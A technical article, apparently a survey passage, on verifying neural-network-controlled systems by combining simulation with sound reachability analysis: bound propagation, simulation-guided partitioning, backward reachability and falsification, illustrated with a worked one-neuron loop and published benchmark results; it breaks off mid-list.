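# Combining simulated trajectories with sound reachability analysis

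## Reachable sets, guaranteed bounds and simulated trajectories

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that a dynamical system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it mainly to check safety: if no reachable state is a collision, the modelled system cannot collide. Simulation takes less computation. An engineer runs the model from chosen starting points and records the states it enters. Each run is quick and precise, but the results cover only the runs tried. Methods that combine the two use simulations to reduce the computation a proof needs, to disprove a property before anyone tries to prove it, or to supply a statistical premise for the proof. Most of this work concerns systems controlled by neural networks. These networks can react badly to very small changes in their input, so testing leaves doubts, and they are large nonlinear functions, so proof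 is hard.

### The closed loop and its reachable set

The system has two parts. The plant is the physical thing (a car, a drone, a pendulum) together with the equations of its motion. The controller measures the plant's state and picks an action; the action changes the state, and the controller measures again. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. In discrete time it reads

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

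where x(t) is the state at step t, usually a list of positions and velocities, π is the controller and f is the plant's update rule. When π is a neural network, each of its layers multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A safety question concerns a set X₀ of starting states, because nobody knows exactly where a car, for example, will be when the controller takes over. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the reachable set step by step. R(0) is X₀, and R(t+1) is the image of R(t) under one step of the feedback loop. To include sensor noise and gusts of wind, the definition allows every disturbance within a known range, whatever its distribution, so one state can have many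 successors.

Safety over a finite horizon means that R(t) shares no point with the unsafe set at any step from 0 to N. It does not guarantee safety at step N+1. For example, in a benchmark from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), a car controlled by a neural network follows another car, which starts anywhere between positions 90 and 110. Over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap between them must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The unsafe set can also change with time, as in the paper's pendulum benchmark, where the limit on the angle applies only from step 10 to step 20.

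For most systems of interest, R(t) cannot be computed exactly. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, a 2022 paper on deep neural network controllers, notes that the reachability problem is undecidable even for conventional control programs with explicit rules. Verifying a simple property of a small ReLU network is NP-complete even without a plant. The analysis therefore computes a larger set, called a sound over-approximation, and proves that it contains R(t). The approach relies on a lemma stated by Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* that if the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set. The converse does not hold, because when the over-approximation intersects the unsafe set, the system may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose,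 and the overlap alone is not enough to determine which.

### Bounds through a network

The oldest tool for computing such sets is interval arithmetic. If each input of a layer lies in a known interval, a weighted sum of them is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower end and every input with a negative weight is at its upper end. The sum is largest at the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both bounds on the sum gives the interval for the neuron's output. Repeating this layer by layer is the simplest form of bound propagation, and it gives a box guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce.

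A loop with one state and one neuron shows what the method costs. Let

x⁺ = x − π(x), with π(x) = ReLU(x)/2 and x in [−1, 1],

where x⁺ is the next state. For negative x the controller does nothing and x⁺ = x. For positive x it halves the state. The true image is therefore [−1, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic first finds that π(x) lies in [0, 0.5] and then subtracts one interval from the other, which gives [−1 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−1.5, 1]. Now let the safety requirement be that x⁺ is at most 0.7. It holds, with room to spare, but the interval bound of 1 does not prove it.

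The system cannot reach x⁺ = −1.5, because the state would have to be −1 while the controller outputs 0.5, and the controller outputs 0.5 only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic lets the state and the control vary independently, although in the loop the state determines the control. Xiang and colleagues call the difference between the computed width and the true width the excess width; here it is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. They also prove that the excess width of a network's output is at most γ times the width of the input, where γ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, multiplied by ξ to the power of the number of layers, and ξ bounds the steepness of the activation function. For a deep network γ can be very large, but the bound shrinks in proportion to the input width, which is why many methods split the initial set into cells and analyse each cell separately.

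Linear bounds keep some of the dependence that intervals lose. Instead of two numbers, the analysis attaches two straight lines to every neuron, one below its function and one above. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the recipe for ReLU on an input range [l, u]. If the range lies wholly on one side of zero, ReLU is itself a straight line there and the bound is exact. If l < 0 < u, then

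αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The algorithm then works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For a lower bound it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear expression in the layer before, and the same replacement repeats until only the network's inputs remain. What comes out is a single inequality, F(x) ≥ a·x + b, valid on the whole input box, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is a matter of picking corners.

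This is the idea behind CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 and which much of the later work uses to compute bounds. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the lines for each neuron depend on the range [l, u] of its input, and running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron gives the tightest ranges.

On the one-neuron loop the calculation fits in two lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies above αx and below (x + 1)/2. An upper bound on x⁺ needs a lower bound on the control, so

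x⁺ ≤ x − αx/2 = (1 − α/2)x ≤ 1 − α/2,
x⁺ ≥ x − (x + 1)/4 = (3x − 1)/4 ≥ −1.

With α = 0 the upper bound is 1, no better than before. With α = 1 it is 0.5, and the computed set is exactly the true image. Any α of at least 0.6 proves the requirement, which plain interval arithmetic could not do. But a single neuron is a very easy test. In a network with hundreds of neurons, no choice of slopes removes all the slack, and the looseness of interval arithmetic on the small loop is a fair illustration of how linear bounds behave on a large one.

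### Why the bounds widen from step to step

Analyzing a single step is rarely enough, since the horizon may be 20 or 50 steps long. The standard procedure uses the over-approximation from step t as the set of starting states for step t+1. The analysis therefore treats any unreachable states it added at one step as reachable at the next, and over-approximates their successors too.

In the one-neuron loop, interval arithmetic expands [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1], [−2, 1] and [−2.5, 1] over the first three steps. The lower end falls by 0.5 at every step, although no trajectory goes below −1. After ten steps, the computed set is [−6, 1], while the true reachable set is [−1, 0.001] to three decimals.

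This growth depends a good deal on whether the analysis treats the controller and the plant separately, as the interval calculation did. Everett and colleagues measured the difference on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. Their method, Reach-LP, substitutes CROWN's lines into the plant's equation before maximising over the current set, so each state keeps its own range of controls. The baseline, CL-CROWN, first bounds the control and then allows every value in that range at every state. Reach-SDP is an earlier method that needs much more computation and is based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

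| Method | Controller and plant | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | together | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | together | 670.26 | 12 |

The paper does not define the error column. For the step-by-step plot of the same experiment, it divides the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states and subtracts 1, and the column presumably uses a similar measure. If so, the first value is very large partly because the denominator is small, since the controller steers the state toward the origin and the simulated states bunch together there. The ranking is still informative. Keeping the controller and the plant together cut the error by a factor of about 400 without taking more time, though the sets computed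 by every method in the comparison still got looser as the steps went on.

Some of the growth comes from the shape of the sets. Many tools put each intermediate set into a box. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), a recent example, puts one around every over-approximation so that the verifier can propagate it efficiently. But a box fits a tilted set badly. Suppose the initial set is a square of side 2 centred on the origin, and the plant, with no controller, rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. After one step the true set is a diamond, and the smallest box around it has side 2.83. The next step rotates that box and needs a box of side 4 to contain the result, while the true set is back to the original square. After one full turn the computed box has 256 times the area of the true set. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, and it occurs even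 when every step gives the smallest possible box.

The obvious remedy is to analyse several steps at once. Akinwande and colleagues encode the network and bounds on the plant as an optimisation problem with integer variables. They distinguish concrete reachability, which encloses the set in a box after each step, from symbolic reachability, which combines the constraints of k steps into one larger problem. The larger problem loses less precision but soon becomes very slow to solve. On a six-dimensional aircraft attitude benchmark, an earlier tool, OVERTVerify, took more than three hours at k = 3. Their own tool, OvertPoly, stayed under three hours even at k = 20, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude looser than OVERTVerify's.

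Looseness of this sort determines whether a proof succeeds. In another of their benchmarks, a cart with an actuator, the state must stay in a four-dimensional box of volume 256 for 20 steps. The established tool CORA, which propagates sets quickly but less precisely, ended with a set of volume about 603. This set is too large to fit in the box, so CORA could not prove the property even though the cart is safe. OvertPoly ended with a volume of about 0.67 and proved the property after more than nine minutes of computing.

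Continuous time adds a second source of over-approximation. A physical plant moves all the time, while a digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its output in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) alternates between two steps, both of which over-approximate. At each reading, CROWN bounds the controller's output. A Taylor model, which is a polynomial with a guaranteed error interval, then propagates the reachable set to the next reading.

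### The view from inside

Simulation, by contrast, can underestimate the reachable set but not overestimate it, because every simulated state is reachable. The usual summary of the simulated states is the sampled envelope, the smallest box that contains them all at a given step.

Four runs of the one-neuron loop, from −0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, end at −0.9, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the sampled envelope is [−0.9, 0.4]. Interval arithmetic gave [−1.5, 1]. The largest reachable value is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and the interval bound overshoots it by at most 0.6. The actual overshoot is 0.5, and a fifth run from x = 1 would lower the estimate to that. Because the limit of 0.7 is between 0.4 and 1, these results don't show whether the loop can exceed it. The interval bound would have been enough to show that the loop stays below a limit of 1.2, and the run from 0.8 would have shown that it exceeds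 a limit of 0.3.

The gap is thus an upper limit on how loose the analysis can be. A small gap shows that the bounds are tight and that the samples nearly reach the extremes of the reachable set. If the gap is large, either the bounds are loose or the samples missed part of the set, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. Everett and colleagues measure the tightness of their bounds against the sampled box, so any sampling error makes the bounds look looser than they are.

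Sampling error can also be much worse than in the small loop. If one initial state in a million leads to a violation, ten thousand runs from uniformly random starts have about a 99 per cent chance of missing every such state. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) say in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies widely on sampling because it scales, but that sampling gives no formal guarantee. They add that reachability analysis gives guarantees but performs worse as the number of dimensions grows.

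The simulated states are reachable, but the envelope around them may contain states that are not. If the reachable set is a ring, a box around samples from it can also cover the hole. In general, the envelope is only guaranteed to lie within the smallest box around the reachable set. An envelope that overlaps the unsafe set therefore does not prove that the system can reach an unsafe state, unless one of the simulated states is in the unsafe set.

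### Guide, witness, evidence

Combined methods use samples in three quite different ways, and the strength of the final claim depends on which.

Xiang and colleagues use simulations to choose where to refine a reachable set. They simulate the network at a number of inputs, take the range of the simulated outputs, and then subdivide only those parts of the input set whose guaranteed output bounds extend beyond that range. The final set is sound regardless of the simulation results because it is a union of guaranteed boxes that together contain the outputs for every input. If the samples all came from one corner of the input set, or the simulator had a bug, the algorithm would subdivide in the wrong places and might return a looser set, but the set would still be sound.

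A sample can also be a witness that a requirement fails. If we tighten the requirement on the one-neuron loop to x⁺ ≤ 0.4, the single run from x = 0.9 refutes it, because that run ends at 0.45. This requires no bound, and it doesn't matter how the value 0.9 was found, because one more simulation checks it. When the loop has disturbances, the witness has to include them. No witness exists for the original limit of 0.7, but a search that fails to find one doesn't prove this, however long it runs.

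Random samples can support a probabilistic claim about future runs. An engineer might draw starting states at random from [−1, 1], see no value above 0.7, and conclude that at least a stated fraction of future runs will stay at or below 0.7. This conclusion allows for a small share of violations, described by its coverage, and a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative, described by its confidence. Conformal prediction is one way to obtain such statements. The conclusion applies only to starting states from the same distribution, so the stated fraction no longer applies if the plant later starts mostly near x = 1.

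A useful way to test an unfamiliar method is to consider how bad samples would affect its claim. If the samples only guide a proof, bad ones make it slower or weaker. If a sample is used as a witness, a bad one fails its check and the property stays undecided. If the samples are used as evidence, bad ones can make the claim false, and the computation may not reveal the error.

In practice, methods combine these uses. Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If the search fails, the pipeline computes guaranteed bounds. If those are inconclusive, it splits the input set, then searches and bounds each piece. If time runs out, it returns "unknown". Every definite answer is therefore a proof or a checked counterexample. An engineer might instead bound the network rigorously but estimate the plant model's error from recorded flights. The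 bounds on the network are still proofs, but the claim about the aircraft depends on the assumption that future flights resemble the recorded ones.

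## Splitting the initial set where simulations show slack

Guaranteed bounds get tighter as the input box gets smaller, so a simple way to improve them is to cut the initial set into a uniform grid, bound each cell separately and take the union of the results. This wastes much of the computation, because the outer edge of the union usually depends on a few cells, and refining the others doesn't move it. Simulations can indicate which cells determine the edge with little computation.

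### The algorithm and its soundness

The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues starts with the sampled envelope of the network's outputs and a work list that holds the whole input box. It repeatedly takes a cell off the list and compares its guaranteed output box, computed with interval arithmetic, with the envelope. If the output box lies inside the envelope, the algorithm keeps the cell whole, because splitting it could not shrink the final box, which has to contain the envelope anyway. Otherwise the algorithm bisects the cell, bounds both halves and puts them on the list. It stops splitting when the cells are no wider than a tolerance ε, and returns the union of all the output boxes.

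The union is sound for any choice of samples, because the kept cells and the cells on the list together always cover the input set. The list initially holds the whole set, and bisecting a cell leaves two halves that cover the same region.

The published listing has a mistake here, because it removes a cell from the list before checking the cell's width. If the cell extends beyond the envelope but is already too narrow to split, the loop ends without putting it back, and the returned union lacks that cell's outputs. An implementation has to add those outputs to the union and continue with the rest of the list. The mistake probably affects only the listing, since the paper's experiment gave the same output range as a complete uniform grid.

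The one-neuron loop, x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2 on [−1, 1], is small enough to follow by hand. Interval arithmetic on the whole set gave an upper bound of 1, so it could not prove that x⁺ stays within the limit of 0.7. Suppose the simulations include runs from both ends, so the envelope is [−1, 0.5], and let the tolerance be 0.25.

| Cell | Guaranteed range of x⁺ | Inside the envelope? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
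| [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1] | no | bisect |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | yes | keep |
| [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | no | bisect |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.5] | yes | keep |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.75] | no | bisect |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.125, 0.5] | yes | keep |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.25, 0.625] | no | stop at the tolerance |

The four final cells prove that x⁺ is at most 0.625, which is enough. A uniform grid of the same finest width gives the same bound with eight cells. Guided splitting made seven bound computations, plus the simulations, so the saving here is small, but it grows with precision. Each further halving of the last cell adds only two bound computations, because the left half always lands inside the envelope, while a uniform grid doubles in size. At a cell width of 2/1,024, guided splitting makes 21 bound computations and the grid needs 1,024.

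Xiang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network that predicts the tip position of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. Both angles ranged from 60 to 120 degrees, and the tip had to stay within a given rectangle. With 1,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.01 radians, the algorithm divided the angles into 397 cells and finished in 0.1423 seconds. A uniform grid with the same tolerance had 16,384 cells and took 4.4254 seconds. Both methods gave the same output range, −12.03 to 1.12 horizontally and 2.84 to 14.89 vertically, and proved the arm safe. The agreement makes sense, because the cells at the extremes determine the outer box, and those cells are equally fine in both partitions.

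Comparing cell counts slightly overstates the guided method's advantage, because the method also bounds the larger cells that it later splits. Reaching 397 cells by bisection takes 793 bound computations, which is about 5 per cent of the number the grid needs, rather than the 2.4 per cent obtained from cell counts alone.

### What a missed extreme costs

The four runs of the loop in the previous section, from −0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, gave the envelope [−0.9, 0.4], which misses both ends of the reachable set. With this envelope the algorithm also splits [−1, 0] and [0, 0.5], which it could have kept whole. It makes 13 bound computations, more than the uniform grid, and gets the same guaranteed range, [−1, 0.625].

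The extra work comes from cells whose true outputs lie between the envelope and the edge of the true output set. Splitting can never bring such a cell inside the envelope, so the algorithm keeps splitting until it reaches the tolerance. If the engineer limits the number of bound computations instead of the cell width, the resulting set is looser. An envelope that is too large leads to too little splitting. If a faulty simulator reported [−2, 2], the algorithm would keep the whole initial set without splitting it and return [−1.5, 1], which is correct but proves nothing useful. None of this applies to partitions that tighten statistical error bounds, where the samples support part of the claim.

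### From one network to the closed loop

Xiang and colleagues extended the method to closed loops by analyzing one sampling period at a time. At each sensor reading, they run the splitting algorithm on the controller to get a range of commands. They pass that range and the current set of states to the reachability tool CORA, which propagates the plant's states to the next reading. In their test, the car ahead brakes, and a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons controls the following car, reading its sensors every 0.2 seconds. They proved that the following car keeps the required gap for five seconds.

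The splitting tightens the range of commands, but the analysis still pairs every state with every command in that range. It therefore loses the dependence of the command on the state, which also inflated the bounds for the one-neuron loop. Everett and colleagues avoid this loss by splitting the set of initial states and propagating each cell through the whole horizon, bounding the controller and plant together.

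They chose the cells with a rule adapted from *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020), which dealt with networks on their own. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues takes the next cell on the list, even if that cell does not currently affect the outer edge. The newer rule is greedy and always refines the cell whose output box extends farthest beyond the envelope.

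In the closed-loop version, the algorithm simulates random initial states to the end of the horizon and forms one envelope around the simulated states at each time step. It then bounds the states reachable from the whole initial set at every step. At each iteration it picks the cell whose computed set lies farthest outside the envelope, measured, for example, at the final step. It keeps the cell if the cell's sets lie inside the envelopes at every step. Otherwise it bisects the cell and propagates both halves from the beginning. The engineer can stop the algorithm after any number of iterations, because it returns the sets for all cells, whether kept or still waiting. It tests the stopping condition before it takes a cell off the list, so it loses none.

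### Better cells or better bounds

The successors to the 2020 method of Xiang and colleagues changed both how cells are chosen and how each one is bounded. The double-integrator experiment in the previous section helps to separate the effects of these changes. Everett and colleagues also ran the 2020 method in that experiment. It took 0.888 seconds and ended with an error of 70,218. That is about a ninth of the error of CL-CROWN, which has tighter network bounds but doesn't split, so splitting more than made up for the cruder interval bounds. But it is still 44 times the error of Reach-LP without splitting.

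Cutting the initial set into 16 cells reduced Reach-LP's error by a further factor of 47. The cells form a uniform grid, so this reduction comes from splitting alone, without using simulations to choose where to split.

In their 2020 experiments, Everett and colleagues compared guidance rules on networks without a plant. Each network had two inputs and hidden layers of 100 neurons, and each splitting method could use at most 100 bound computations. They measured error as the extra area of the computed output box relative to the true one.

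| Bound method | Choice of cells | Error, one hidden layer | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | no splitting | 77.7 | 8,170,000,000 |
| Intervals | next on the list | 4.06 | 316,000,000 |
| Intervals | greedy | 3.44 | 267,000,000 |
| CROWN | no splitting | 3.29 | 242,000 |
| CROWN | next on the list | 0.0123 | 0.203 |
| CROWN | greedy | 0.0532 | 0.118 |

On the shallow network, splitting alone and CROWN alone each reduced the interval error by a factor of roughly 20. Together they reduced it by a factor of up to 6,300, far more than the product of the two separate factors. On the deep network, splitting did little for interval arithmetic but reduced CROWN's error by a factor of about two million. A likely reason is that CROWN is exact for any ReLU neuron whose input range stays on one side of zero. As a cell shrinks, more neurons meet that condition, and once they all do,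 the bound for the cell has no slack. Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between neurons however small the cell is, so its error falls only in proportion to the cell's width.

The choice between the two guidance rules matters much less than either of these. The greedy rule did better on the deep network, but its error was four times larger than the other rule's when CROWN was used on the shallow network.

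The greedy rule made more difference in a repeat of the robot-arm test with a two-second time limit. Replacing the older rule with the greedy one, while keeping interval arithmetic, cut the error by 80 per cent, and adding CROWN brought the reduction to 96 per cent, so each change reduced the error about fivefold. The comparison favours the greedy method somewhat, because the target was the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex shape containing them. The greedy rule can measure distance from a hull, whereas the older algorithm always targets a box.

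### Guidance without samples

A partitioning method can also use the reachability analysis itself to decide where to split. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) splits a cell when its computed box grows too fast. At the start of each control period, the algorithm propagates the box for a fraction of the period, measures how much wider it has become and extrapolates the width to the end of the period. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the box along every axis.

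The paper supports this with a bound on the distance between the edges of the computed box and any true trajectory inside it. Up to constants for the plant's sensitivity, the bound at time t is

e^(ct)·w₀ + (e^(ct) − 1)/c · (δ_N + δ_w),

where w₀ is the initial width of the box, δ_N is the slack in the network bounds, δ_w is the size of the disturbance and c is the rate at which the box expands. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width fades with time. If c is positive, it grows exponentially, and halving w₀ offsets only ln 2/c of elapsed time.

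A growth test picks different cells to split than the sampled envelope does. In the one-neuron loop, one step of interval arithmetic makes every cell of positive states 1.5 times wider and leaves the width of cells of negative states unchanged. The growth test therefore treats [0, 0.5] like [0.5, 1], although only the second affects the upper bound. The sampled envelope is the better guide for a single step. Over a longer horizon, the growth test has the advantage that it can split a box midway through the run, when the box starts to expand. The greedy method of Everett and colleagues has to go back to the initial set and propagate both halves again.

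Harapanahalli and colleagues save further time by reusing a large cell's network bounds for the smaller cells inside it. This works because linear bounds that hold on a box also hold on every part of it. Each extra cell then requires only propagating the plant.

On the double integrator, their method produced a reachable set of area 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, while a uniform partition with Reach-LP produced one of area 0.010 in 3.15 seconds. Greedy simulation-guided splitting did worse than the uniform partition. Its area was 0.53 after 0.91 seconds and 0.088 after 2.16 seconds, while a coarse uniform partition had an area of 0.15 after 0.21 seconds. Part of this gap may come from the measure. The comparison uses the area of the union of all cells, but the greedy rule splits cells to shrink the outer box and leaves coarse cells in the interior. If the reachable set is thin and tilted, these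 cells can fill much of the box without extending it. The extra area wouldn't matter when checking a single limit on one coordinate, but it might when steering past an obstacle next to the set.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead into it. If none of them is a possible initial state, the system is safe. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) first ignore the network and compute a box containing every state from which some permitted control would reach the unsafe set. They split this box because it can be very large and bounds on the network over all of it are loose.

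The algorithm again uses samples to choose the cells. It simulates trajectories from random states in the box and forms an envelope around the states whose trajectories reach the unsafe set. It then repeatedly splits the cell farthest from this envelope, placing the cut so that all of those states fall on one side. It stops splitting a cell once the linear constraints have no solution there, which proves that no state in the cell leads to the unsafe set.

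For a quadrotor model with six state variables that had to avoid an obstacle, the coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had five cells along each axis, 15,625 in all, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting with a budget of 750 cells took 28 seconds.

Backward analysis works better on some problems regardless of how the cells are chosen. In another of the paper's tests, a robot starts directly in front of an obstacle, and the network steers it above or below depending on its exact position. A forward analysis that uses one box per step has to enclose both routes, so the box also covers the obstacle between them. Splitting the initial set would help if the cut followed the network's decision boundary, but such a cut is hard to arrange. The forward analysis failed after 0.5 seconds, and the backward analysis, with 12 guided cells, proved safety in 2.0 seconds.

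In backward splitting, however, finer cells stop reducing the error after a certain point. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute this to how the analysis goes back more than one step. To compute the states two steps from the unsafe set, it needs network bounds that hold over the entire set one step away, and it can't reuse the tighter bounds found for individual cells. The researchers therefore split the unsafe set as well. Each piece has a smaller set of predecessors, so a single bound over that set is tighter. For the same computation time, combining the two kinds of splitting reduced the error nearly tenfold compared with using either alone.

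### The cost of dimension

A uniform grid needs about k cells along every axis, or kⁿ cells for n state variables, to reduce the excess width by a factor of k. The two-joint robot arm needed 128² cells. A four-joint arm would need 128⁴ cells, about 268 million, for the same tolerance, and the analysis would take around 20 hours at the measured speed. Everett and colleagues also analysed a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. Cutting every axis of that model once would produce some 10⁸¹ cells.

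A long horizon makes this worse. Under the bound of Harapanahalli and colleagues, when c is positive, keeping the first term constant up to time T requires cells narrower by a factor of e^(cT), and therefore e^(ncT) times as many cells on a uniform grid.

Guidance lowers these numbers, but they still grow exponentially. Guidance works best when the extreme values come from a few small regions, such as a corner of the initial set. If they come from an entire face, the fine cells must cover that face, and their number grows exponentially with its dimension. The contraction-guided method also produces 2ⁿ new cells each time it splits one, or 64 for a six-variable quadrotor.

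Random samples also become less useful in high dimensions. Suppose the largest output occurs at one corner of the initial box. The chance that a random initial state lies within 5 per cent of that corner along every axis is 1 in 400 for two variables and 1 in 64 million for six. The simulated envelope then falls well short of the true edge, and the algorithm wastes computation splitting cells whose bounds can never fit inside the envelope.

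Much of the more recent work on closed loops tries to improve the bounds themselves. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) still lists partitioning as a way to get tighter reachable sets, but notes that it takes more computation than one-step methods. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reduces the slack without adding cells. It expresses the controller's output as a linear function of the state, plus a guaranteed error, and carries that function into the plant's Taylor model, which preserves the link between state and command through the step. The software that Li and colleagues describe similarly bounds the controller and plant together as one computation. When it splits the input set by branch and bound, it stops refining a cell once the cell's bound is enough to decide whether the requirement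 holds there.

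## Searching for a violation before attempting a proof

If a requirement is false, a verifier that can only prove safety keeps splitting cells until its time runs out, because at least one cell always contains a violating state and no sound analysis can clear that cell. A single simulated run that breaks the requirement would show that it is false. Engineers call the search for such a run falsification, and many verification tools try it before they attempt a proof.

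### A requirement as a number

Falsification tools compute how close each simulated run came to a violation, which makes the search more effective. This margin, called the robustness value, is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. The tools search for the initial state, inputs and disturbances that give the smallest margin, and stop as soon as they find a negative one.

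Most tools accept requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time, and compute the margin from the formula. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that starts at rest. Its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so the margin is 120 minus the top speed in that window. The search picks the throttle setting at seven points in time and the brake setting at three, and the simulator interpolates between them, so the search minimises the margin over ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 and the margin is about 0.4.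 With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the margin is about −0.2 and the run is a witness.

The minimisation is harder than this example suggests. Taking minima and maxima puts kinks in the function and can create many local minima, so most tools use optimisers that need no gradients. Combining requirements measured on different scales causes another problem. If the margin is 500 revolutions per minute for engine speed and 10 for vehicle speed, joining them with "and" gives the smaller number, 10, which doesn't show whether the engine speed is getting closer to its limit. Requirements on the selected gear are worse. The gear is a whole number, so the margin stays constant, at 0.5 for example, over wide ranges of inputs, and the optimiser has no direction to follow.

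### Simulating first in practice

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four entrants handled 12 benchmarks in the neural network controller category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. On most of the benchmarks, CORA starts by simulating random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run as a reachability computation to rule out numerical error. If none does, it attempts a proof for the whole initial set. CROWN-Reach combines bounds on the controller and plant with a sampling-based falsifier. To falsify a requirement, JuliaReach chooses a single initial state and propagates it with set-based analysis, so its simulation is already validated.

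Of the 23 problem instances in its results, CORA proved 14, though one proof holds only for a smaller initial set than the benchmark specifies. It found violations in seven and left two undecided. Violations can be quick to find. On a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, CORA found each of the five violations in less than 0.07 seconds, while the three proofs took between 0.12 and 0.22 seconds. The slowest of the 14 proofs, for a robot avoiding an obstacle, took 412 seconds.

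The collision-avoidance benchmark also shows why a search has to vary more than the initial state. After each advisory from the network, the pilot can choose among several accelerations. When the aircraft starts with a climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA proves safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration but finds a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. A search that tried only the middle acceleration would therefore have missed the violation.

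A spacecraft-docking benchmark was one of the cases where CORA found neither a violation nor a proof, after running for 95 seconds. The simulated runs looked stable, but the computed reachable set grew so much over the 40-second horizon that the proof failed.

### What the search and the proof can pass to each other

If a search finds no violation, the runs that came closest to one still show where the proof will be difficult. The smallest margin found also shows how tight the bounds must be, because no sound analysis can prove a larger margin.

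In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2, with a limit of 0.7, a search for a violation finds the worst case at x = 1, where x⁺ is 0.2 below the limit. Interval arithmetic on the whole initial set overestimates the largest x⁺ by 0.5, which is more than this margin, so the proof needs smaller cells. The worst case shows that they are needed near x = 1. A single cut at x = 0.65 is enough, because it gives two cells with upper bounds of 0.65 and 0.675. This takes three bound computations, including the one on the whole set, while the bisection algorithm in the previous section used seven. An automatic tool would have to find a suitable cut by trial, but it could use the search result to start near x = 1.

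Reachability analysis can also guide the search. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) uses a reachability algorithm to compute linear constraints on the states, which shrink the optimiser's search space. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies a similar idea to conventional control software. A program with k branches can take kᴴ branch sequences over H steps, too many to simulate one by one. RampoNN groups the sequences and computes guaranteed bounds on each group's margin, using a neural network as the model of the plant. It discards the groups whose margin must be positive and ranks the rest for the falsifier. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find violations by up to 98.27 per cent.

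Discarding groups is riskier than reordering them. The method assumes an upper limit on the plant model's error. If the real error is larger, a discarded group may contain a violation that the falsifier will never find.

### Searching a fitted model

Some industrial models take hours to simulate once, so a search that needs hundreds of runs is impractical. Many tools therefore fit a surrogate, a simpler model that runs much faster, and search that instead. They then simulate the original model only at the points where the surrogate predicts a violation.

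One kind of surrogate comes from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a longer list of quantities, called observables, that evolve linearly. Take the system

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + x₁².

The squared term makes it nonlinear. Adding a third observable, x₃ = x₁², gives x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + x₃ and x₃⁺ = 0.81x₃, so all three equations are linear. For most systems, no finite list of observables makes the equations exactly linear, so the surrogate uses many observables and fits linear equations to simulated trajectories. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) uses about 70 observables for some of its benchmark systems.

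Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, built a search on this idea. It starts with one random simulation and then repeats four steps:
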